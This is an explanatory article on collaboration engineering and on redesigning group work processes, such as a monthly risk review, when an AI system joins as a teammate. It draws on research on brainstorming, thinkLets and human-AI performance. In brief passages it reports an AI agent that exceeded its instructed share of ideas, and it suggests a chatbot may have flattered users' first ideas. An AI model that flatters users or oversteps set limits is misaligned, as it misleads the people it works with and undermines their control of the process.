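# Designing collaborative work when one teammate is a machine

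## Collaboration design and the idea of a machine teammate

Collaboration engineering is an approach to designing repeatable group work practices that people in an organisation can run without a professional facilitator, someone who plans and guides a group's work without deciding its content. In *Collaboration Engineering*, two of its founders, de Vreede and Briggs, trace it to a 2001 conference paper on techniques for novice team leaders. The founders had groups of people in mind, but since 2017 some of the same researchers have been asking how to design work for a group that includes an AI system, and how much of the older method still applies.

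### Why groups need a designed process

In the 1950s Alex Osborn, who proposed brainstorming, claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958. They had people brainstorm for twelve minutes, either in groups of four or alone, and then pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once. These "nominal" groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the four ties all involved groups of two.

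Brainstorming groups might lose productivity because members coast when only the group's total counts, fear the others' judgement, or lose ideas while waiting for someone else to finish talking. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate these explanations. In one, 48 schoolboys brainstormed alone or in fours, and the experimenters told some that they would assess each boy's output and others that they would assess only the pooled output. Individual assessment raised productivity, but working in a group still lowered it substantially, so coasting could not be the main cause. When the experimenters varied the waiting directly, it accounted for most of the loss. A later review of three decades of this research, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), adds that taking turns interferes with people's thinking but other people's ideas can also stimulate it, so a group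 that eliminates the waiting might do better than its members would separately.

Researchers use the terms process gain and process loss for the output a group gains or loses by working together instead of separately. Much of the loss in brainstorming comes from a rule about who may speak when, which a designer can change.

### The facilitator as bottleneck

A group support system is software through which a group contributes, sorts and rates ideas, often in parallel and anonymously. When everyone types at once, nobody has to wait for a turn. In studies reviewed in *A Seven-Layer Model of Collaboration* (Briggs, Kolfschoten and colleagues, 2009), groups brainstorming electronically outperformed both talking groups and nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled.

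Yet many organisations abandoned these systems within one to three years, even when they had evidence of triple-digit returns on investment. De Vreede and Briggs attribute this to complexity, since most teams did not know how to design a good process or configure the software for it. Briggs, De Vreede and Nunamaker (2003) had given much the same explanation in *Collaboration Engineering with ThinkLets to Pursue Sustained Success with Group Support Systems*. Users had to understand how each function was meant to affect a group, which was demanding, so organisations hired expert facilitators to run the software for them.

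With a facilitator and the right technology, a group could cut project time by as much as 90 percent, according to research cited in *Collaboration Engineering* (de Vreede, Briggs and Massey, 2009). But facilitators were expensive, and they tended not to stay because articulate problem-solvers who are comfortable with technology get promoted or leave to become consultants.

### Packaging the skill

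Collaboration engineering tried to give groups a small part of a facilitator's skill without giving every group a facilitator. A collaboration engineer designs a process, and a practitioner, who is a domain expert and not a facilitation professional, runs it repeatedly. Briggs, Kolfschoten and colleagues (2006), in *Defining Key Concepts for Collaboration Engineering*, limit the approach to valuable, recurring tasks, since each use adds to the benefit of the design work and nobody benefits from learning a method for a task that never recurs. This division of work also makes the designer's job harder. A facilitator can improvise when a meeting goes wrong, but a practitioner usually can't, so the process has to be simple and sturdy enough to work with different participants on different days.

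The best-known case is ING, a financial services group. In 2002 its management decided that risk managers should assess operational risks together with the staff of each business unit, which meant hundreds of workshops a year. The company knew what an assessment had to contain but did not know how to do one in a group. A collaboration engineer drafted a process with ING's experts, piloted it in one business unit, spent half a day walking twelve senior risk specialists through it, and then offered two-day training courses. Over ten years, more than 600 risk professionals took the training and ran thousands of workshops.

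The developers of the approach reported these figures, and they acknowledge that few large field studies exist. The figures are good evidence that ordinary professionals can learn in two days to run a scripted group process, but they don't measure how many more risks people found in the workshops than they would have in a normal meeting.

### The thinkLet

The unit in which the skill changes hands is the thinkLet, a reusable, scripted group technique, described by its tool, its setup and its script, and meant to have a predictable effect on a group. (David Tobey coined the word in 2001, by analogy with "applets", according to *Thinklets for E-Collaboration*.)

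An invented case makes this concrete. Five managers meet once a month to review their company's risks, and they have just brainstormed sixty of them, with plenty of overlap. A thinkLet named FastFocus turns a pile like this into a short, clean list:

- **Tool:** anything that can give each manager a page of ideas and also display one public list.
- **Setup:** the leader spreads the sixty risks over at least five pages and gives one page to each manager.
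- **Script:** the leader calls on each manager in turn to name the most important risk on the page that is not yet on the public list, and writes it there. If it sounds like an earlier entry, the leader asks whether the two are the same or different. Then the managers swap pages and go round again. From the third round the leader asks the whole group at once, and stops when nobody wants to add anything.

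The cue card for FastFocus also lists when not to use it. FastFocus produces a list whose meaning everyone agrees on, but it does not assess whether the ideas are good. For that, the card recommends StrawPoll, a thinkLet for rating ideas.

By 2009 researchers had codified about sixty thinkLets. They had also loosened the first of the three elements, because a technique tied to one program was useless to anyone without it. The newer descriptions specify capabilities, such as a page that everyone can see, which either software or a wall of sticky notes can provide. ING piloted its process on a group support system, then rolled it out worldwide mostly with flipcharts and paper.

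Small changes to the script can have large effects. Briggs and colleagues, in their 2009 paper, describe an experiment in which the script told anonymous brainstormers the output of an average group and added that anyone producing less was below average. The number of ideas rose by about 30 percent. Making the same remark as a rude joke raised it by roughly another 30 percent. In other work, reordering twenty prompts changed the number of creative ideas by up to 300 percent. Some of these effects plainly depend on people caring how they compare with others, and there is no obvious reason to expect a machine to care. A later variant, the AI-ThinkLet, therefore adds a setup and script for machine participants.

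### Six patterns and a stack of decisions

Designers choose a thinkLet by what it does to the group's ideas. Collaboration engineering sorts these effects into six patterns of collaboration. The example thinkLets come from de Vreede and colleagues' 2009 list.

| Pattern | What changes | Example thinkLet |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The group has more ideas to work with | LeafHopper: members add detailed ideas on a fixed set of topics |
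| Reduce | The group concentrates on fewer ideas | FastFocus, as above |
| Clarify | Members agree more on what the ideas mean | FastHarvest: pairs extract the key ideas on topics the leader assigns |
| Organise | The group sees better how the ideas relate | PopcornSort: members quickly sort ideas into categories |
| Evaluate | The group knows better what each idea is worth | StrawPoll: members rate ideas against criteria |
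| Build consensus | More members are willing to commit to a proposal | CrowBar: members discuss the reasons behind a disagreement |

Some papers call the last pattern "build commitment". A single activity often produces more than one of the six patterns. FastFocus, for example, reduces and clarifies at the same time.

Choosing a thinkLet is only one of a designer's decisions, and it comes fairly late. In a 2009 paper, Briggs and colleagues arranged these decisions in seven layers: goals, products, activities, patterns, techniques, tools and scripts. *A Six-Layer Model of Collaboration* (Briggs, Kolfschoten and colleagues, 2014) condensed them to goals, products, activities, procedures, tools and behaviours.

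In a risk review, the goal might be to find the risks that nobody has yet brought under control. The product might be a list of risks, each with a rating for likelihood and impact and a plan for dealing with it. The activities are the sub-tasks that build the list, the procedures are how the group completes those sub-tasks, and the tools and behaviours are the means of carrying out the procedures. A change to one layer may require changes to every layer below it, but the layers above can stay as they are. If the managers move from flipcharts to software, for example, they need new instructions but not a new goal.

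It isn't obvious where a machine belongs in this stack. As software, it looks like a tool. But if it also suggests risks and argues with the managers about theirs, it has behaviours too and takes part in the procedure alongside everyone else.

### How the question of machine teammates arose

In January 2017, researchers from North America, Europe and Asia took up this problem at a one-day workshop at HICSS, an annual information systems conference in Hawaii. Fourteen of them continued with web conferences every two weeks. Part of the group wrote stories about future collaboration, and the rest criticised them. The resulting 2018 paper, *Machines as Teammates* by Seeber, Bittner and colleagues, contains four scenarios that give the machine very different jobs.

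The first is a monthly risk review. Sandra, a carmaker's marketing chief, presents reassuring studies of the company's image to the board. Diesels make up 45 percent of the cars the company sells, and Watson, a system there to challenge the presenter, asks about the driving restrictions German cities are planning for them. Sandra hadn't thought of this. She whispers to a second system, Butler, to look up how many customers would be affected, and based on the answer the board puts the issue on its watch list.

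In the second scenario, an AI system filters bug reports from a crowd of software testers and fixes most of the bugs itself. Luke, who is responsible for the project, reviews twenty reports that the system had discarded with less than 95 percent confidence and finds two important bugs that it had wrongly marked as duplicates. In the third, farmers' tractors keep breaking down. A machine assembles the records and brings in a team of engineers but can't find the cause, and a human engineer notices that ethanol in the fuel may be reacting with a plastic part. In the fourth, a system running an advertising campaign breaks the project into packages, hires fifty freelancers, divides them into teams and suggests how they should start.

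The machine is a critic in one story, a filter in another, then a researcher, then more or less a manager. Seeber and colleagues followed the stories with questions, some of them about collaboration engineering. They asked how smart technology affects each of the six layers, what changes the field's design methods might need, and what format a designer should use to document a process that includes a machine.

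For a fuller agenda in 2020, Seeber, Bittner and colleagues, in *Machines as teammates*, surveyed 65 collaboration researchers. Respondents first wrote down any research questions that occurred to them, which yielded 270, and then worked through prompts such as "ethical" and "technical", which yielded another 549. (The prompting technique was an adaptation of LeafHopper, so the field was using its own methods on itself.) The twelve authors sorted the 819 contributions into three design areas:

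- the machine itself, including its appearance, senses, conversation and reliability;
- the collaboration, meaning the design of the team, the task and the work practice;
- the institution around it, including liability and training.

They also identified 17 "dualities", effects that could turn out well or badly. For instance, trust might grow or collapse, and decisions might improve while people lose the ability to criticise them.

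All of this is informed opinion. The respondents were researchers, eight of them co-authors of the agenda, and the survey left out people who run meetings for a living. The agenda is valuable for its questions. For anyone who already has a method for designing group work, the most important is how ready "our tools and techniques for engineering collaborative processes" are for modelling future processes. The agenda does not answer it.

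When Seeber and colleagues published their research agenda in 2020, the machine teammates it discussed did not exist. They described their opening scenario, a machine on an emergency response team, as hypothetical, and wrote that a machine teammate would have to be more capable than the chatbots and digital assistants of the day. More capable machines now exist. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a pipeline in which AI agents carry out a systematic review of research, from the search to the statistics, with minimal human involvement. The agents followed citations to 15,495 records, screened the title and abstract of each, and kept 2,403. They read these in full, gave a reason for each decision, accepted 420 papers and extracted 1,955 measurements from them. The researchers set the rules in advance and spot-checked 30 papers at each stage. Finding information and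 weighing it against criteria were among the abilities Seeber and colleagues wanted in a future teammate. These agents worked in a pipeline, though, and not in a meeting with managers, so the example shows what they can do but not how a group should work with them.

### Four terms

The 2020 agenda defines machines as teammates by a list of abilities: they draw inferences, find relevant information, debate whether claims hold up, propose solutions and take part in decisions with people. By 2026 a list like this lets in too much, because an assistant that only ever answers one person in private could meet most of it. It is more useful to look at the machine's place in the group. A **machine teammate** is an AI system that contributes to a group's shared task as a member would, instead of only responding to one user's commands. In the boardroom story Watson qualifies and Butler doesn't, even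 though Butler may be just as clever. (Some researchers reject the word "teammate" altogether.)

A **human-machine team** is at least one person and one machine teammate who work towards a common goal and depend on each other's work. The five managers and a machine are such a team if the managers build on the risks it raises and it takes account of theirs, but not if it only sends a monthly report that nobody opens.

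*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines the other two terms. **Augmentation** means that people and AI together do better than people alone, and **synergy** means that they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. The paper illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same design and AI accuracy on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. That is augmentation without synergy, and the AI alone would have been the better choice if only accuracy mattered. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent, which is synergy.

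Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people who talk about the promise of human-AI combinations mean synergy, since otherwise they would just use whichever of the two is better. Augmentation is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In both the 2024 and 2026 reviews, the average combination achieved augmentation but not synergy.

For the risk review, a test of augmentation compares five managers working with the machine to five managers meeting as usual. A test of synergy also needs a run in which the machine does the risk review alone, and that run is easy to leave out. Of the 1,955 measurements in the 2026 review, only 171 included a result for the AI working alone.

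## The established design procedure and its assumption that every participant is human

Collaboration engineers have a standard procedure for designing a process like the risk review. *A Design Approach for Collaboration Processes* (Kolfschoten and de Vreede, 2009) divides it into five steps: diagnose the task and the group, split the task into activities, choose a thinkLet for each activity, build an agenda, and validate the design. The designer documents the results along the way. Kolfschoten and de Vreede describe collaboration, seen as a system, as "a group of people, interacting purposefully, possibly using technology". This definition assumes that every participant is human, which there was little reason to question in 2009.

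### Where the procedure comes from

Kolfschoten and de Vreede started from general problem-solving methods, which involve identifying a problem, analysing it, looking for alternatives, choosing one and implementing it. To find out how these methods should apply to group work, they surveyed professional facilitators. Almost 200 responded, and 89 questionnaires were usable, 39 of them from people who had run more than a hundred sessions. At least 87 percent of those experts reported doing each of the tasks that became the first four steps, and all of them made an agenda. The researchers added the validation step themselves, because a chain of thinkLets can go wrong even if each one is individually predictable.

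The researchers couldn't tell from the survey how facilitators choose one technique over another, so they gave sixteen facilitators a concrete case and had them think aloud while designing a process for it. The facilitators kept weighing whether the group would reach its goal, how much time and effort that would take, and whether the participants would accept the process. They also had to consider what the practitioner could handle.

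Over four years, 37 students in Omaha and Delft then used the procedure, written up as a booklet, to design a process for a law enforcement organisation that had to agree on which cases to work on. Kolfschoten and de Vreede revised the booklet after each round. It grew from 20 pages to 60, the average grade rose from 7.9 to 8.5 out of 10, and the students rated the description of the steps 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness. But the researchers did the grading, two of the four versions had only five users each, and no comparison group worked without the booklet. Nor did the trials test whether a group would do better work with one of the resulting designs. (De Vreede and Briggs later called them "four field studies", which is generous.)

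The procedure is therefore a careful record of what experienced facilitators do, and there is some evidence that beginners find it helpful. That is a reasonable basis for using it with groups of people.

### The risk review, designed for five managers

Suppose the five managers run finance, operations, sales, IT and personnel, and meet for sixty minutes a month to review risks. The finance manager will lead the meeting and has no training as a facilitator.

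In the diagnosis, the designer first settles the goal and the product with the managers. Each risk on the final list needs a plan, but five people can't write ten plans in an hour, so the meeting will only name an owner for each risk, who will write the plan afterwards. (Kolfschoten and de Vreede list homework among the options for splitting up a task.) Then the designer looks at what each manager stands to gain or lose, and whether they will accept the result and put in the effort. Here the designer learns that operations owned half of last month's list and felt picked on. The resources are an hour, a room and software with a shared page, with paper as a fallback. Finally, the designer considers the practitioner, the finance manager, who knows the subject but would struggle with a complicated process.

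The second step is to split the task. If the company already has a method that works, the designer starts from that. If not, the designer starts from an industry standard, or, if there is none, works backwards from the product. To produce a rated list of risks with owners, for example, the group has to list many risks, narrow them to fewer that everyone understands in the same way, rate them, and agree on what to do. Of the six patterns, these steps use generate, reduce and clarify, evaluate, and build consensus.

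For the third step, Kolfschoten and de Vreede provide a map of which thinkLets can follow which, since the output of one has to be usable as the input of the next. With only five people, OnePage is enough for gathering risks. Everyone types on the same page at the same time. The group can use FastFocus, StrawPoll and CrowBar for the rest.

The fourth step turns the thinkLets into an agenda, including the exact wording of every question, which Kolfschoten and de Vreede consider one of the most vital parts of a design. The result might look like this:

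| Minutes | Activity | Question or instruction | Result | ThinkLet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Open | This is last month's list. What has changed? | Agreed scope | none |
| 5–17 | Gather risks | What could cost us money or customers in the next three months? One sentence per risk. | About sixty risks | OnePage |
| 17–37 | Shorten the list | Which risk on your page matters most and isn't on the list yet? | About ten distinct risks | FastFocus |
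| 37–43 | Rate | How likely is each risk, and how bad, from 1 to 5? | Ratings | StrawPoll |
| 43–55 | Discuss disagreements | Why did some of you rate this high and others low? | Revised ratings | CrowBar |
| 55–60 | Assign | Who will write the plan for this risk? | One owner per risk | none |

To validate the design, the designer can run a small pilot, walk the finance manager through it, act it out by answering the questions as the managers might, or ask a colleague to look for flaws. FastFocus is the part most likely to fail. It gets twenty minutes here, while a sample agenda by Kolfschoten and de Vreede gives it forty. In research that de Vreede and Briggs review, facilitators also found narrowing a group's many ideas to a few the hardest kind of activity to lead. If the pilot overruns, the designer goes back a step or two, perhaps asking the managers to send in their risks the day before,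 and tries again.

### The same review with a machine in it

Now the group gets a sixth member, a language model that can read the shared page and write risks on it. The designer returns to the diagnosis checklist, which has seventeen entries about the participants. Most of them, including age, sex, expectations, motivation and whether the participants know each other, have no useful answer for a machine. The designer can still ask what the model can contribute, but the answer depends on what someone gives it to read, such as last year's incidents or the insurance claims. The checklist has no entry for what the model reads or for who may see what it produces from that material. If it has read the personnel files, the sales manager may learn something from the shared page that sales should not see.

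Kolfschoten and de Vreede warn that technology can fail, but their example is a power cut, which everyone notices. If a machine teammate writes a fluent warning about a supplier the company dropped two years ago, the error is easier to miss, so the design needs a step where somebody would catch it.

Splitting the task produces a sequence of activities, and the unspoken rule is that the whole group does each of them. With five managers this is reasonable. With a machine, the designer has to decide for every activity whether the machine takes part, works alone beforehand or stays out, and the 2009 procedure gives no help with that. (A separate method, interdependence analysis, does.)

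The problem becomes more specific when the designer chooses thinkLets. *AI-ThinkLets for Brainstorming* (Schwabe, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2025) adds an AI participant to OnePage and keeps the original advice on when to use it. OnePage suits five or fewer participants, or six or more if they brainstorm for less than ten minutes. It is a bad choice if the designer expects more than eighty ideas, because participants may be overloaded with information. The risk review meets these conditions, with five people, twelve minutes and sixty ideas.

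If the machine counts as a sixth participant, twelve minutes is too long. But the limits on people and minutes are meant to prevent overload, and they only control the number of ideas well when everyone types at roughly human speed. A machine that contributes as much as the average manager adds twelve risks and brings the page to 72, which is still fine. Without a limit, it could push the page past eighty before the sales manager finishes typing one risk. Setting a limit is not quite enough, because the machine may exceed it. Schwabe and colleagues told their agent to contribute 14 percent of the ideas, about one person's share in a group of seven, and it contributed 20 percent.

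The group then has to deal with all the extra risks during FastFocus, which was already the tightest part of the hour. In a small pilot reported in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), researchers who used their personal AI tools under deadline pressure repeatedly had trouble taking in and integrating the output. The pilot doesn't show that AI caused all of these difficulties, or that the research got worse. Still, a design that speeds up gathering risks but leaves the sorting unchanged invites the same trouble.

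The agenda's time column gives durations. A machine needs only seconds to list risks, so the designer also has to decide when those risks should appear. The managers may just elaborate on them if they are on the page from the start, but may have no time left to read them if they appear only after the managers run out of ideas. The agenda format has no place to record this choice, the machine's instructions, or which model it runs on.

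Acting out the process works as validation because the designer can imagine being a manager. Nobody can usefully imagine being a language model, but the designer can ask the model the real question twenty times in an afternoon, which would be impractical with five managers. This makes validation easier, but the supplier may later replace the model, and then the designer has to validate the process again even though the agenda hasn't changed.

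### Six assumptions about the participants

In 2018 Seeber and colleagues asked which "as-yet unnoticed tacit assumptions" might affect whether machines take on roles in collaboration. The 2009 procedure and the techniques it draws on rest on at least six assumptions about participants. Some are stated explicitly. The others are inferences from how the techniques work, which a collaboration engineer could dispute.

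| Assumption about participants | Stated or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| They share tacit knowledge of how to behave | Inferred | The instructions cover the task and mostly leave manners out |
| They contribute at similar, limited rates | Inferred | OnePage has limits on people, minutes and ideas |
| They are there because they have a stake in the outcome | Stated | The checklist covers individual stakes and reasons for taking part |
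| Motivation, anonymity and status affect them | Motivation and organisational level stated, anonymity inferred | Kolfschoten and de Vreede list the first two in the diagnosis; group support systems can hide who wrote what |
| Each has one vote and can be held responsible | Mostly inferred | The checklist covers decision power, and majority decisions are one way for a group to commit itself |
| Success includes their satisfaction | Stated | Kolfschoten and de Vreede name satisfaction and commitment among the criteria for evaluation |

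A manager who reads "one sentence per risk" knows to keep the sentence short, not to repeat what a colleague has just typed and not to sound like a press release. Schwabe and colleagues found thinkLets surprisingly useful as prompts for an AI agent, but the agent lacks this tacit understanding, and thinkLets leave out such things as tone and length. They also point out that a designer normally picks participants to suit the goal of the meeting, and that this choice never appears in the script. An operations manager brings experience, worries and blind spots that nobody has to write down, whereas a machine needs a written description of who it is supposed to be.

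A stake in the outcome makes people put in effort. It also keeps them honest up to a point, since a manager who raises a false alarm in March has to face the same colleagues in April. But it might also lead the operations department to keep quiet about the ageing boiler. Kolfschoten and de Vreede want the design to accommodate individual interests as far as possible, so that people accept the result. A machine has no department to protect and can list the boiler as a risk, which is a good reason to include one in the review. It also has nothing to lose from raising forty far-fetched risks, so the design has to restrain it.

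Motivation, anonymity and status are different, because they still matter for the five managers even if they mean nothing to the machine, and the machine can affect all three. In the experiment reported in *Fostering Innovation with Generative AI* (2025), a language model strengthened participants' anonymity by editing their ideas to better hide who wrote them. Some groups also had an AI collaborator that suggested ideas of its own. Its ideas were more innovative than the participants', but it did not make the participants significantly more innovative. Status can get in the way more directly. Seeber and colleagues cite a study in which expert polygraph examiners became no better at detecting deception when they worked with an AI system. The system challenged their decisions, which threatened their confidence in their own expertise, and they disregarded its correct recommendations. The designer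 of the risk review should therefore find out whose expertise the machine threatens. It may well threaten that of the finance manager, who has always had the figures and is now supposed to lead the meeting.

Voting relies most heavily, though not explicitly, on the assumption that every participant is human. If all five managers rate a risk 3 for impact, the average is 3. If the machine also votes and gives it a 5, the average is 3.3, which might be tolerable. But someone could also run ten copies of the machine, and if they all vote 5, the average becomes 4.3. The rule "one participant, one vote" works only if everyone can count the participants, and whoever configures the machines decides how many there are. The simplest solution is to leave the machine's rating out of the average and show it alongside.

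Responsibility is a more familiar problem. Each risk needs an owner by the end of the meeting, and that person must be able to explain later why the plan failed. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that AI can join a discussion as a team member but that humans must lead and be responsible for the final decision. In its example, an AI system takes part in a plant's maintenance meetings, and the team would regularly discuss how well the system is doing and which tasks it could take over, such as coordinating the repair date and assigning the repair crew. A designer who follows the 2009 procedure settles the roles during the diagnosis, before anyone has worked together. This works much better for people whose abilities the company already knows than for a newly installed machine.

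The designer now needs to measure satisfaction only among the managers, but it may move in the opposite direction from the other measures of success. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Indra Widi Tamtama, I-Hsuan and colleagues (2026) replaced human roles in design thinking, a structured method for developing new products and services, with AI agents. The procedure became more efficient, but people trusted the human facilitators and participants more. The designer therefore needs to decide beforehand whether a risk review succeeds if it produces a better list but the managers stop believing in it. It probably shouldn't count as a success, because the managers have to carry out the plans.

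### Leave the method alone, start again or extend it

The best reason for leaving the method alone is that it has outlasted earlier technologies. De Vreede and Briggs observe that practices last as long as they are needed, even as people move on and technologies change. ThinkLets also no longer depend on particular tools. This argument treats the machine as only a tool, which is much disputed, and so places it in the tool layer with the flipchart. The managers still have the stakes, the votes and the responsibility, so the method is still meant for the right people.

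Some teams do treat AI this way. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, found that teams writing a document together treated the AI agents' output as a shared resource. If the machine in the risk review did its work the day before and the finance manager handed out ten of its suggestions on paper, the agenda would hardly need to change.

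This stops being true when the machine writes on the page during the brainstorm. Collaboration engineering's own model of a thinkLet separates capabilities, such as those a flipchart provides, from the actions that participants take with them. It has six kinds of action: add, modify, associate, judge, aggregate and delete. A machine that adds risks and judges the risks other people add is taking actions, so it belongs in the part of the model that describes participants, regardless of what the managers call it.

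People who would rather start again can appeal to predictability. A thinkLet is useful because a practitioner knows roughly what will happen, and Kolfschoten, de Vreede and colleagues (2010), in *Collaboration 'Engineerability'*, call it a key assumption of the whole approach that designers can predictably design collaboration. The evidence for these predictions comes from people. De Vreede and Briggs reviewed 331 publications on collaboration engineering in 2019, but existing research had concentrated on human-only teams, as Schwabe and colleagues point out. Many of the techniques also exist to counter specific human weaknesses, like having to wait for a turn or fearing what the boss will think. Seeber and colleagues, in 2018, credited machines with unlimited attention, millisecond reflexes and infallible memories. Language models make things up, so the claim about memory needs correcting,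 but this makes them even more unusual as teammates.

Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that people systematically misjudge generative AI if they think of it as either conventional technology or a human teammate, because it does better than any human on some tasks and fails in brittle, opaque ways on others. For software teams, LeadDev's *Designing human-agent engineering teams* (2026) recommends borrowing from the design of distributed systems and defining four layers: work, coordination, shared context and governance.

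This is a strong argument against assuming that FastFocus will work as usual with a machine in the group, but a much weaker one for abandoning it, because five of the six participants still have to wait their turn and still worry about the boss. The new proposals also overlap with existing practice, since defining the work and its coordination is more or less what a collaboration engineer does when splitting the task and building the agenda. The 2009 procedure includes little on shared context and governance, but a designer can add them.

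The remaining option is to extend the method, which collaboration engineers have done before. Randrup and Briggs (2017), in *Collaboration Engineering Methodology*, compared the five steps with established methods such as Six Sigma and found that the steps didn't cover planning a project, rolling out the result or improving it later. So they placed the existing design steps in a longer sequence that runs from assessing opportunities through development and deployment to improvement. They refined it over two years with consultants in the United States, Sweden and South Africa, some of whom adopted it for their own clients. This is only a partial precedent, because they added phases before and after the five steps, while a machine teammate requires changes within them.

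Schwabe and colleagues changed OnePage itself, turning it into an AI-ThinkLet, and conclude that designers do not have to start from scratch. Similarly, Young-Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) want to revisit the design space of group brainstorming support now that a group can include AI co-workers. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) sorts its recommendations by stages taken from research on human teams.

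Extending the method looks like the best of the three options for the risk review, mainly because the gaps are specific enough to fill one at a time. But Schwabe and colleagues tested only one thinkLet, with six groups of students, and it covers the easy part of the hour. They picked brainstorming partly because it tolerates errors. One strange idea among sixty does no harm, and somebody may even improve on it, whereas a strange rating in StrawPoll or a confident bad argument in CrowBar can push a real risk off the list. The assumptions about stakes, votes and responsibility also matter most in those two activities. Until someone has tested extended versions of them, the cautious choice is to let the machine write on the page from minute 5 to minute 17 and to run the rest of the meeting without it.

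## Deciding whether to add a machine, and in what role

The cautious plan for the risk review lets the machine write on the shared page for twelve minutes. This assumes that the managers are better off with a machine and that writing on the page is the right job for it. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether people do better with AI, but most pair one person with one system, and very few involve a group of five who already know each other.

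### Whether people do better with a machine

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 measurements from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74 percent of people working alone. But the combinations scored 0.23 lower than whichever was better, the people or the AI, so there was augmentation (a gain over people alone) without synergy (a gain over both).

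The average combines very different results. In decision tasks, where participants choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse by 0.27. In creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. With only 34 measurements of creation tasks, that gain could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Who was better at the task to begin with mattered even more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the machine. In more than 95 percent of the systems they looked at, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the experiments mostly tested how well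 people judge when to follow it.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Creation tasks looked promising, so the researchers recommended more work on generative AI for them. Their 2026 review covers only generative AI and shares almost no experiments with the earlier one. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but lost to the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments left out. The two reviews' margins of error overlap, so the results aren't evidence that combinations now do worse than before.

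In the 2024 review, neither explanations from the AI nor dividing the task between people and AI made a significant difference, though only three experiments had divided the work in advance. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and that a division of labour was associated with better results on both measures. They tested these factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the findings as hypotheses for future experiments. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, so the 0.53 may be somewhat too high, although a standard check for missing studies found none.

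Both reviews include only peer-reviewed experiments, which are often published a year or two after the work is done, so they probably cover little on the strongest current models. The two field experiments described below used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the 2024 pattern holds, stronger models will help people more but make synergy rarer, because it is harder for a person and an AI together to beat an AI that already outperforms people. In the 2026 data, too, people gained most from AI where the AI alone was stronger.

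Given the right documents, then, a current model may well write a better list of risks than the five managers could write with its help. The risk review is still worth holding, and augmentation is enough for it, because the managers know things that are in no document and have to carry out the plans. They are unlikely to do that well for risks they had no part in choosing.

Older research on teams, as opposed to pairs, is even more discouraging. In *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) found that adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust, and that mixed teams usually did worse than all-human ones. In one simulated emergency response, teams made up only of AI agents did best and mixed teams did worst. Most of these studies predate capable language models, and Schmutz and colleagues think many of the AI "team members" in them were really tools.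 The studies are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do in a meeting, but they still give good reason not to assume that an extra member helps.

### Two field experiments

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. The 791 employees who took part each spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, such as a new product or a new kind of packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the solutions from 1 to 10 without knowing how they had been produced.

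| Who did the work | Solutions | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Share among the top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

The experiment's best-known result, that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it, matters to a company that is thinking of replacing a colleague with a machine. For five managers who are going to meet anyway, the comparison between pairs with and without AI is more relevant. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on quality and produced a larger share of top solutions, but both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.24 and p = 0.19). With 241 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small real gain, so it doesn't show that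 AI is useless to people who already work together. But this is its weakest comparison, and it doesn't prove that a machine improves a team.

The experiment is more informative about where in the process AI helped. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, picked one and developed it. With AI, the five ideas were better on average. But pairs without AI picked the best of their five about half the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. Picking at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people judge ideas less well when they didn't come up with them. They can't be sure, partly because participants may not have used the AI to choose. The ideas people picked with AI were still better, since they had better ones to pick from.

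The sample was 776 people in the 2025 working paper and 791 in the published version. The 15 extra people appear to be those who didn't complete the surveys.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) compared a machine partner directly with a human one. The October 2026 revision covers 2,234 Americans recruited online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Of these, 976 worked with another person and 1,258 with a GPT-4o agent that could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but could not submit an ad. Participants had 40 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had.

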